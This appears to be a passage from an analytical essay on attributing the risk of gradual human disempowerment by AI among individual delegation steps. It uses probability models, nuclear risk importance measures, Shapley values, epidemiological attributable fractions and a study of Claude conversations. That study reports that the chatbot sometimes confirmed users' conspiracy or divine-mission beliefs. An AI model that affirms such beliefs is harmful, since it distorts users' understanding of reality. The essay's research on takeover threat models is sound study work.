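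Suppose someone blocks step A and leaves B and C as likely as before. People then lose control only if B and C both happen, which has a probability of 0.25. Blocking A therefore removes 0.25, or half of the total. Blocking B or C instead would do the same, so the three reductions add up to 0.75, which is 150% of the total.

Each reduction is correct, but each assumes that the other two steps are still possible. Once someone has blocked A, blocking B removes the remaining 0.25, and then blocking C removes nothing.

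### Importance measures

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants know this problem well, because a serious accident usually takes several failures. They use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could combine to cause it, and they rank those failures with importance measures. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) notes that an analyst must first decide how finely to divide the plant into events and which measure to use. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists five measures in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). One concerns uncertainty, and the other four suit different decisions about the three steps.

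*Risk reduction worth* is how much the risk would fall if a component never failed. Blocking A cuts the total from 0.5 to 0.25, a difference of 0.25 or a ratio of 2. Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommend this measure in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983) for choosing the improvements that would reduce risk most. It would suit a regulator that can block only one step.

*Risk achievement worth* is how much the risk would rise if a component were certain to fail. With A certain, people lose control if either B or C happens, so the total rises to 0.75, 1.5 times its original value. Vesely and colleagues recommend this measure for deciding which components to keep reliable through maintenance. A regulator could use it to decide which existing restraints to guard most closely.

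*Birnbaum importance* is the rate at which the total changes with one component's probability. The total is 0.75 if A is certain and 0.25 if A is impossible, so A's Birnbaum importance is 0.5. This is also the probability that A is pivotal, which it is when exactly one of the other steps happens. A safeguard that cut A's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the total by 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. An organisation choosing between taking step A and refusing it should use this measure. Risk achievement worth would understate the difference, since it compares taking the step with a total that already includes an even chance of taking it.

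*Fussell–Vesely importance* is the most common measure in this kind of analysis, according to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024), but engineers define it in two ways. The NRC's glossary defines it as the fraction of the risk that disappears when a component can't fail, and by that definition each step scores 50%. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines it as the probability that a component's failure contributed to an accident, given that the accident happened. Engineers usually calculate this probability from minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough for an accident. The model's minimal cut sets are A with B, A with C, and B with C. Three of the four bad combinations contain a minimal cut set that includes A, so A scores 75%, and the three steps together score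 225%.

The two definitions differ on whether to count the combination in which all three steps happen. The glossary's version leaves it out because blocking A would not have helped. The cut-set version counts it because A and B were together enough. The but-for test and Wright's test differ in the same way. Once people have lost control, the chance that A was a but-for cause is 50%, and the chance that A was a cause under Wright's test is 75%.

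The difference between the two versions rarely matters in a nuclear plant because failures there are rare. If each step had a probability of 0.01, the two versions would give 66.4% and 66.8%. The difference matters when the steps are likely, as many delegation steps probably are. The cut-set version suits an investigator who knows that control has been lost and is deciding where to look. It doesn't measure what blocking the step would have achieved.

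The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". In some applications a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, while others used different numbers. These cut-offs rest on the assumption that accidents are rare. In the three-step model no step's risk achievement worth could exceed 2, because the starting risk is 0.5 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

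The committee also warned that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. It thought decisions are best made by estimating the total risk under each option, where possible. For the three steps, this means comparing a risk of 0.5 with one of 0.25, without assigning a share to A.

These methods are also difficult to transfer to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can break a power grid into parts with known failure rates but can't do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihoods in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. One band might run from 0.1 to 1, which would include both the reduction of 0.25 and the Shapley value of one sixth, so assessors may not notice that they still have to choose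 between the two measures.

### Why the reductions do not add up

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three steps. The total probability of losing control is

P = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

Each of the first three terms is the probability that a particular pair of steps happens. Each includes the case in which all three steps happen, so that case is counted three times, and the last term subtracts the two extra counts. With every probability at 0.5, P is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

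Blocking A sets a to zero, which removes ab, ac and −2abc. Blocking B removes ab, bc and −2abc. Adding the three reductions therefore counts each pairwise product twice and −2abc three times, which gives 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.

The reductions would always add up if the total were a + b + c, because no term would contain more than one step. The ten marksmen are an example, since only one of them can fire the fatal shot. Steps interact when the effect of one depends on whether another happens, and the total then includes terms that multiply steps together.

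Blocking any one of the three steps makes a difference of 0.25, and three times 0.25 is 0.75. So no rule can give each step 0.25 and have the shares add up to 0.5.

The size of the mismatch depends on how likely the steps are. If each has the same probability p, the three reductions come to 6(1 − p)/(3 − 2p) of the total:

| Probability of each step | Total risk | Removed by blocking one step | Three reductions as a share of the total |
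|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 193% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 150% |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.281 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.162 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When the steps are rare, almost every loss of control involves exactly two of them. Blocking either step would have prevented it, so each such case is counted twice and the sum approaches 200%. When all three steps are certain, blocking any one of them prevents nothing, because the other two are enough. The organisation that hands over all twenty sign-offs on one morning is in this position.

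At 0.75 the reductions happen to add up exactly, because the effects of double counting and spare steps cancel out. The steps interact as much as before, so shares can add up to 100% even when the steps don't act separately.

### The Shapley value and its price

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, gives up the exact difference and keeps the total. Imagine allowing the steps one at a time in a random order, with every step not yet allowed still blocked. The first adds no risk, because one step can't cause a loss of control. The second raises the risk from 0 to 0.25, and the third raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. Each step is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its average addition is

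(0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 1/6.

The three steps get equal shares, which add up to 0.5. The Shapley value splits each term in the formula for P equally among the steps that appear in it, so A gets ab/2 + ac/2 − 2abc/3.

For any number of steps n, let v(S) be the risk when only the steps in the set S are allowed. The share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The second bracket is what step i adds to the set, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before it.

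The usual argument for this rule is that it follows from four axioms, which *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) sets out for engineers whose inputs are correlated:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
2. Symmetry: two steps that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
3. Nullity: a step that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
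4. Additivity: if two risks add together, a step's share of the combined risk is the sum of its shares of each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on this to divide the risk of an extreme event, measured against a safe baseline, among the actions of individual AI agents, and concludes that the division is unique and fair. Uniqueness follows from a theorem, but fairness depends on whether the axioms suit the purpose.

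Additivity is the hardest of the axioms to justify on grounds of fairness. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, showed that additivity and nullity can both be replaced with monotonicity, the principle that a player's share must not fall if the player's contribution to every set rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this principle.

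Monotonicity rules out dividing the total by scaling down the reductions. Scaling the three reductions of 0.25 until they add up to 0.5 gives each step one sixth, as the Shapley value does. Now suppose B also creates a separate danger that adds 0.1 to the total with or without A and C. The total becomes 0.6, and the reductions for A, B and C become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Scaling these until they add up to 0.6 raises A's share to about 0.176. If B's separate danger later disappeared, A's share would fall back to one sixth although its contributions had not changed, which monotonicity forbids. Under the Shapley value, A's share stays at one sixth throughout, and B's share rises by the full 0.1.

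If we accept these principles, a step's share no longer measures how much risk blocking it would remove. In the model, a step's share is a probability of one sixth, but blocking the step removes a probability of one quarter. Two steps have shares that add up to one third, but blocking both would remove the whole risk. A share can also overstate the effect of blocking a step. If all three steps are certain, each still gets a third of the risk, although blocking any one of them removes none of it.

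Unequal steps make this worse. When the organisation hands over its sign-offs in all-or-nothing contracts for twelve, six and two, the Shapley value assigns two thirds of the loss to the contract for twelve and one sixth to each of the others. But cancelling only the contract for six would not reduce the loss.

We could require that no step or group of steps bears more risk than blocking it would remove. Game theorists say that a division that meets this condition is in the *core*. For the three contracts, only one division qualifies, and it puts the whole loss on the contract for twelve. When all three steps of the model are certain, no division qualifies. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) extends another of Young's results. It reports that with four or more players, no rule that always picks a division from the core can satisfy even a weaker kind of monotonicity, which requires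 that no member's share falls when only that member's group has a higher total.

The Shapley value gives equal shares to steps with the same role in the formula, even if one organisation took its step carelessly and another took reasonable precautions. If the formula counts only how many sign-offs the organisation has handed over by the end, each of the twenty monthly handovers gets a 5% share, including the six that came after control was lost. The rule also requires a risk estimate for every combination of steps. Three steps have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million, and nearly all of them are situations that nobody has observed.

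The Shapley value therefore suits decisions in which the shares have to add up, such as dividing a bill or setting contributions to a compensation fund, but not decisions about whether to take a step.

### Attributable fractions above 100%

Epidemiologists have had the same problem for decades. They measure the importance of an exposure by its attributable fraction, the proportion of disease that would disappear without it. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* writes this as

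[P(disease) − P(disease | do(X = x₀))]/P(disease).

The term do(X = x₀) means that someone intervenes to set the exposure X to a baseline value x₀, such as not smoking. The calculation that uses this term gives 50% for each step in the model.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 3 among people who only drink, 4 among people who only smoke, and 12 among people who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%.

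The two fractions add up to 142% because some cases needed both habits. If neither habit ever prevents cancer and no case had more causes than it needed, then 1 of the 12 cases would have occurred anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only alcohol, and 6 needed both and so count toward both fractions. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* extends the definition to sets of factors. Without either habit, the rate would fall from 12 to 1, so together the habits account for 92% of the cases.

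Rothman and Greenland describe a mistake people make when they forget the overlap. In the 1970s, scientists at the U.S. National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and concluded that too little cancer was left for work to account for 40%. But a single case can be attributable to both smoking and asbestos at work, so the sum of the percentages has no upper limit, and subtracting the other causes from 100% doesn't show how much is attributable to work. A bank would make the same mistake if it argued that because competition accounts for 90% of the risk of losing control, its own decisions can account for no more than 10%.

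Sometimes even a rough division is impossible. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn calls the trait environmental. Each farmer notices only the factor that varies on his own farm. Both the genes and the corn are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to either.

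Shares also add up to more than 100% in real studies. Estimates of global deaths from oesophageal cancer in 2017 attributed 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, for a total of 115.8%. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, bring the total down to 100% by giving interactions their own shares. They attribute 41.9% to the five factors acting separately, 32.7% to their interactions and about 25.4% to everything else.

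This method is tidy, but Lee and Wu don't say how to divide the harm that smoking and alcohol cause together. The method also needs several assumptions that they admit are difficult to check, including that at most one sufficient set of causes can be completed in any person at any moment. This assumption leaves little room for harms with more causes than they needed, so the method would be a poor fit for the twenty simultaneous handovers.

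Their other example shows why such shares do not predict a policy's effect. They attribute 18.5% of deaths from oral cancer among Taiwanese men to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7% to smoking alone, 27.1% to the two together, and the rest to neither. If a campaign ended betel chewing, deaths would fall by 45.6% (18.5% + 27.1%), because the cases that needed both habits would also disappear. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats the overlap as an advantage, since it gives health authorities more than one way to prevent the same case.

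Shares can also fail to add up to the right total because of a faulty calculation. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes two exposures that never affect the same person. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples theirs. Together they account for 44.4% of cases, but the calculated fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%. The total is too high because the formula calculates each fraction as if the other exposure didn't exist. Removing the exposures one at a time from the actual population gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. Two organisations could make the same mistake if they estimated the risks of their own steps in separate reports, each assuming that the other would do nothing.

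Even fractions that do add up to 100% can be misleading. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either of two substances and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. Either substance alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both people ill. The numbers would be the same if the first person were sensitive only to one substance and the second only to the other. Removing either substance prevents half of the illnesses in each scenario, but an illness is overdetermined only in the first. Counts of how often a harm occurs can't always show how its causes combine.

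### A common driver behind the steps

So far the three steps have been independent. Suppose instead that a common driver, such as intense competition between firms, is present with probability 0.5. If it is present, all three steps happen, and otherwise none do. Each step still has a probability of 0.5, and the total probability of losing control is still 0.5.

Blocking A no longer reduces the risk, because B and C still happen whenever the driver is present. Blocking two of the steps would remove the whole risk, as it does when the steps are independent, and so would blocking the driver.

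| Measure for one step | Independent steps | Common driver |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by blocking the step | 0.25 | 0 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.5 | 1 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fussell–Vesely, from cut sets | 75% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Three of the measures fall to their lowest value, and the cut-set version of Fussell–Vesely rises to its highest. The Shapley value stays the same, because any rule that treats the steps alike and assigns shares adding up to 0.5 must give each step one sixth. You therefore can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether blocking a step halves the risk or leaves it unchanged.

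An analyst who knew only that each step has a probability of 0.5 would be in the same position. Assuming that the steps were independent would happen to give the right total, but it would put the benefit of blocking one step at 0.25 instead of 0. To tell the cases apart, the analyst would need to know how often the steps occur together. Exactly one step occurs in three cases out of eight if the steps are independent, and never if they have a common driver.

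Nuclear engineers deal with drivers such as earthquakes by calculating the risk separately for each level of severity. They estimate the probability that a component will fail at a given strength of shaking, which the NRC calls the component's fragility. They then combine the failures at that level and weight the results by how often such earthquakes occur. For the three steps, this method gives a risk of 1 with the driver and 0 without it. Once we know whether the driver is present, blocking A makes no difference.

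### A rising forecast as news

Suppose now that the steps would take place on different dates, and an observer who knows the model updates a forecast after each one. If all three steps happen, the forecast goes as follows:

| Model | Before any step | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Common driver | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

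When the steps are independent, the forecast rises to 0.75 after the first step, because people will lose control if either of the other two happens. When one driver triggers all the steps, the first step proves that the driver is present, so the observer knows that people will lose control.

Each rise reflects what the observer learned from the step about something that was already true. In the driver model, counting the rises as added risk would assign 0.5 to the first step and nothing to the others, although blocking the first step would have changed nothing either. A falling barometer raises the forecast probability of a storm in the same way, but holding its needle still doesn't prevent the storm.

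The notation from epidemiology makes the difference exact. The forecast after step A is P(loss | A), the probability of losing control given that A has happened. The effect of A is

P(loss | do(A)) − P(loss | do(not A)),

the difference between the risk when someone makes A happen and the risk when someone prevents it. In the driver model P(loss | A) is 1, but making A happen or preventing it leaves the risk at 0.5 either way, so the effect is zero.

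Suppose banks automate their lending whenever a cheap, reliable system comes on the market. A regulator that sees the first bank automate has good reason to expect the others to follow. If the regulator had forbidden that bank to automate, the others would still have done so, and the regulator would only have found out later.

The rise isn't equal to the effect even when the steps are independent. The risk is 0.75 with A and 0.25 without it, so A has an effect of 0.5, but the forecast rises by only 0.25. The forecast had already allowed for an even chance that A would happen. For an independent step with probability a,

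rise = (1 − a) × effect.

If A had been 99% likely, the forecast would have risen by only 0.005 when A happened, although the effect would still have been 0.5. A step that everyone expects can therefore be very dangerous and barely change the forecast. The forecast can also change a lot after a surprising step that has no effect, if that step is a sign of something else.

The forecast also falls when an expected step fails to happen. In the independent model, it drops from 0.5 to 0.25 if A doesn't happen. Averaged over the two possibilities, the forecast after the date of step A is still 0.5, as it must be for anyone who updates correctly. In a history that ends badly, the rises add up to 1 minus the starting forecast. That is 0.5 here, but if the starting forecast had been 0.1, the rises would have added up to 0.9, which is nine times the risk to be divided.

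Estimating an importance measure from past cases can introduce the same confusion. An analyst might estimate risk achievement worth by dividing how often people lost control after step A by how often they lost control overall. In the driver model this gives 1/0.5, or 2, the highest possible value. The true value is 1, because making A happen adds nothing to the risk.

An observer may not know which model is right. Suppose the observer thinks that independent steps and a common driver are equally likely. Step A then raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1, while the effect of A, averaged over the two models, is 0.25. If B and C happen too, the observer should be 80% confident that there was a common driver, because all three steps happen with probability 0.5 under the common-driver model and only 0.125 under the independent model. There is still a 20% chance that the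 steps were independent, in which case blocking one of them in advance would have halved the risk.

Someone deciding how urgently to prepare for a loss of control needs a forecast of its probability, whatever made the forecast rise. An organisation deciding whether to take step A needs to know how much the step would change that probability, and if it already expects to take the step, its own forecast may not move when it does.

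## Whether AI disempowerment meets the conditions for such a division

The calculations with three steps worked because everything in them was given. To divide the real probability that people will lose control to AI, an analyst would need:

1. steps that we can count, with a rule for where one ends and the next begins
2. an outcome clear enough that people could agree whether it had happened
3. a causal model that gives the risk if someone blocks a step
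4. knowledge of how the steps depend on one another
5. a purpose that tells us which rule of division to use.

Climate change comes close to meeting these conditions. We can measure both carbon dioxide emissions and warming, physicists know roughly how lower emissions would affect the warming, and New York's legislature has decided what purpose the shares serve. The calculation still becomes unreliable at the last link, from warming to a particular flood, and with delegation to AI the difficulties arise much earlier in the chain.

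### What counts as one step

Suppose people lose control only if a ministry hands its budget to AI and a bank hands over its lending, and both do so. The Shapley value assigns half of the loss to each handover, because each is necessary. Now suppose the ministry records its handover as two steps, drafting the budget and approving it, and AI controls the budget only once both have happened. Each of the three necessary steps now gets a third, so the ministry's share rises from half to two thirds, although nobody has done anything differently.

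The ministry's share of the loss grows as its records become more detailed. With m necessary entries, its share is m/(m + 1), or 91% for ten entries.

Splitting has the opposite effect when either handover would have been enough alone. The bank and the ministry again start with half each. If the ministry records its handover as two halves, the bank's handover completes the loss unless both halves come before it, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The bank therefore gets two thirds and the ministry one third. An organisation that wanted a small share could work out whether its handover was necessary or redundant, and record it whole or in parts accordingly.

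The organisation with twenty sign-offs has the same problem. The Shapley value gives each handover a 5% share. Suppose the organisation treats its payments sign-off as two, approving a payment and releasing it, and people lose that sign-off only when both halves have been handed over. Each half completes the loss of control if the other half and exactly thirteen of the remaining nineteen sign-offs come before it, which happens in one order out of thirty. The two halves together therefore get 1/15, or 6.7%, and the share for each of the other sign-offs falls to 4.9%.

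The effect of blocking a step depends less on how the steps are counted. If the ministry's and the bank's handovers are both necessary for the loss, the bank would prevent all of it by refusing, no matter how many steps the ministry's handover is counted as, but the bank's share of the loss would change with the count.

The axioms behind the Shapley value can't determine what counts as one step, because they apply to a list of steps that someone has already drawn up. Courts and legislatures have usually avoided this problem by choosing a unit, such as tonnes of emissions or years of asbestos exposure. If an oil company splits into two, the halves together have the same emissions as before, so dividing the damage by tonnes gives them the same total share.

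Delegating decisions to AI has no common unit for measuring the size of each step. A bank may automate ten thousand small loan decisions a day, while an army may hand over a single decision about when to fire. The bank's step is much larger if we count decisions, but the army's is larger if we count the lives at stake. The choice of unit would therefore largely determine each step's share of the risk before anyone had estimated that risk.

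It can also be hard to say when a step happened. For example, a bank might buy a system that recommends which loans to approve. Over two years its staff stop disagreeing with the recommendations, and then the bank dismisses them. The transfer of authority could date from the purchase, from the habit of agreeing or from the dismissals.

### When people would have lost control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as disempowered only if they have permanently lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way of restoring it. This definition is good enough for deciding what to worry about, but not for a division, because two analysts could disagree about how much influence is "meaningful" or which ways of restoring it are "realistic". The loss must also be permanent, which depends on the whole future, so nobody could confirm on any particular date that it had occurred.

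Whether refusing a single step would prevent the loss of control depends on the threshold. Suppose the organisation hands over all twenty sign-offs on one morning. If losing control means being unable to take the decisions back, which happens at fourteen handovers, refusing one would not prevent it. If it means having no human sign-offs left, refusing any one would. The Shapley value gives each handover 5% under both definitions, so the analysts would report the same shares even though they meant different outcomes.

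One way round this is to divide an amount instead of a probability. If human influence shrinks little by little, each step could get the amount it removed, as each employer's dust can account for part of a worker's silicosis. But somebody would have to measure influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a simple formula that shows the difficulty:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, C_control for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and stop them, and G for the gap between the two. As the paper acknowledges, neither C_AI nor C_control has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet calculate G, and the formula is shorthand for a comparison. Even a widening gap wouldn't establish that control was inadequate, because existing safeguards might still have a comfortable margin.

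### Stages of a pathway and steps by different people

Advocates of probabilistic risk assessment for AI think that breaking a catastrophe into parts makes its risk easier to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to write down a chain of events that leads from some feature of an AI system to a harm. The assessors then estimate how likely each event is, given the ones before it. A simplified chain for misuse would be

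P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

Assessors can use evidence for one link without having evidence for the others. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence of how likely a real attacker is to do so. Assessors also have to record their assumptions, so a critic can see which number to dispute.

This is an advantage over a single guess about the whole catastrophe. But the links are stages in one route to harm, whereas delegation steps are acts by many different people. The delegation pathway in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* runs from a transfer of consequential authority to the erosion of human agency, then to the loss of realistic ways to restore it, and finally to permanent disempowerment. Every handover by a bank or ministry could belong to the first stage, so an estimate of that stage's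 probability would not show what part any one bank played.

The stages don't have natural shares of the risk either. Suppose a chain has three stages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the total risk is 0.045. Preventing any one stage removes all of that risk. The Shapley value gives each stage 0.015, however likely it is, and describing one stage as two would change all the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues say that organisations can use their estimates to find which parts of a pathway contribute most to the risk. For a chain like this, it makes more sense to ask which stage someone could make less likely, and how much money and effort that would take.

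The numbers come mostly from judgement. Assessors can draw on tests, theory, comparable events and one another's opinions, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. The likelihood bands are broad, and the uncertainty grows along the chain. If each of four stages has a probability between 0.1 and 1, the product lies between 0.0001 and 1. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results will be imprecise and perhaps not perfectly reproducible, but argue that a rough, documented estimate is a better basis for decisions than calling something "plausible", especially when the potential harm is very large. That is a good reason to estimate the total risk this way, but it doesn't help an organisation compare two delegation steps whose effects are each much smaller than the width of a band.

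The method wasn't designed to divide risk into shares. A spreadsheet converts each scenario's severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level found for each group of the system's features. This keeps the worst danger visible but doesn't show how risk accumulates across scenarios. If a system has twenty independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a 2% chance of happening, the report card would reflect the 2%. The chance that at least one happens is 33%, which falls in the method's highest band of likelihood.

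Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly with how assessors look for scenarios. In what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine one feature of a system at its maximum plausible level and hold the others constant. They can then examine pairs of features, but for larger combinations the method relies on catalogues of known or imaginable threats. If an assessor applied this procedure to the twenty sign-offs of an organisation that had handed over none of them, they would find that no single handover or pair of handovers would cause a loss of control, because the danger appears only with the fourteenth.

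The framework can describe slow harms. In one example, an AI system's biased diagnoses cause small harms that add up, other hospitals adopt similar models, and medical practice adapts until it relies on them. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the framework assesses a single AI system, and it treats the other hospitals as conditions that worsen that system's harm. If ten hospitals each commissioned such an assessment of their own system, all ten assessments could include the same accumulated harm, and adding up their results would count it ten times. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves call for better ways to model failures that are correlated across several AI systems.

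The report card also sorts scenarios, by default, into six kinds of systemic risk: erosion of the social fabric, unravelling of the economy, failures of critical infrastructure, and breakdowns in governance, the environment and public health. A state that ran smoothly without needing its citizens might not count as any of these, although assessors can add their own categories.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't score how likely the failures are or give a probability of extinction. It argues that each link in a pathway needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link doesn't support the rest. It also rejects a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because these factors matter differently in different pathways.

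Its analysis still helps in judging single steps. The ways back it lists are effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A bank can therefore judge, without knowing the total risk or its share of it, whether a particular handover would remove one of them. Automating loan approvals leaves a way back open if the bank keeps experienced staff, but dismissing the last people who know how to assess a loan may close it.

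The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Numbers make sense for the early parts of the delegation pathway, where assessors could measure how often staff overrule a system or how long it takes to restore a manual process after a failure. Assessors have nothing comparable to measure for the final stage, in which a whole civilisation loses every way to regain control. A figure for the entire pathway would depend mainly on that final stage, which nobody can test.

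### Steps that provoke resistance

A common driver such as competition makes delegation steps happen together, but Jedlička points out that one step can also provoke people to prevent others. He objects that the gradual scenarios leave out such resistance, and bases this on how people have responded to disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI.

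He expects AI to create supporters too. People whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend its expansion, and people who become attached to AI companions may speak up for them. Those who lose work or autonomy may organise against it. He imagines blocs of "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

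We can add both reactions to the three-step model, in which people lose control if at least two of the steps A, B and C happen. Step A has a probability of 0.5, and so do B and C if A doesn't happen. If A does happen, it may change the chances of the other two:

| If step A happens | Risk with A | Risk without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C stay at 0.5 each | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Supporters raise B and C to 0.8 each | 0.96 | 0.25 | +0.71 |
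| Opponents cut B and C to 0.1 each | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

When A provokes strong enough opposition, it lowers the total risk. Blocking it would raise that risk from 0.22 to 0.25. The Shapley value still gives A a small positive share, just under 0.007, because A adds a little risk when it comes second in the order. Anyone who read that share as the harm A did would think A had raised the risk when it had lowered it. An analyst therefore has to know how people will react to a step before saying whether it adds to the risk, and the reaction could differ between countries.

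Jedlička doesn't put his argument in terms of overdetermination, but it affects whether the outcome has more causes than it needs. A bank's handover is redundant only if enough other handovers will happen and stay in place. If protests, strikes or new laws can reverse them, a step that looked redundant may be pivotal. He also stresses that one decision can fix the direction of a whole industry, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. On this view, single steps may matter more than the gradual scenarios imply, but it is harder to tell in advance which ones will.

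There are reasons to doubt that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers usually had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that AI will remove that need. Jedlička replies that the workers at risk now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He gives no probabilities and leaves later research to specify when each reaction would be decisive. His argument is a good reason not to assume that the outcome is overdetermined, but it doesn't rule out overdetermination.

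He also raises the problem that a forecast can change what it predicts. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Predictions about AI can likewise help to bring about what they predict, or prevent it by leading people to act. If a regulator announced that one company's handovers accounted for a fifth of the risk of disempowerment, customers might leave, rivals might change their plans and legislators might intervene, which would make the calculation out of date.

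### A rate per conversation

Researchers have begun to measure something related to disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

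Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that he was the victim of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

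About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential to distort reality. That would be about 28 million a year. They don't treat such rates as a first estimate of how much each conversation contributes to humanity's loss of control. If someone assumed a 10% probability of permanent disempowerment and divided it equally among those 28 million conversations, each would get about four chances in a billion. The result would be the same if the conversations had no effect on the outcome, because the calculation doesn't include their effect.

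To estimate the effect, we would need to know what would have happened otherwise. Someone who didn't ask Claude whether to leave her partner might have asked a friend or another chatbot and received worse advice. The study observed conversations without a comparison group, and the researchers recommend randomised trials.

The harm Sharma and colleagues measured also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose a programmer hands all her work to Claude, understands what it is doing and gets exactly what she wanted. By the study's definition she isn't disempowered, and its initial screening was designed to remove purely technical conversations like hers. Yet replacing human work is central to gradual disempowerment. Software development, the use that may matter most to the economic argument, made up about 40% of the conversations but had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment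 in the study. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment of the kind they measured. They suggest a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects human values, but they didn't test it.

A rate per conversation also depends on what counts as one step. Many of the severe cases went on for dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If a user had spread the same exchanges over ten conversations, there would have been more conversations in total, and a classifier that saw each one separately might have missed the pattern. The researchers list their inability to follow people across conversations as a limitation.

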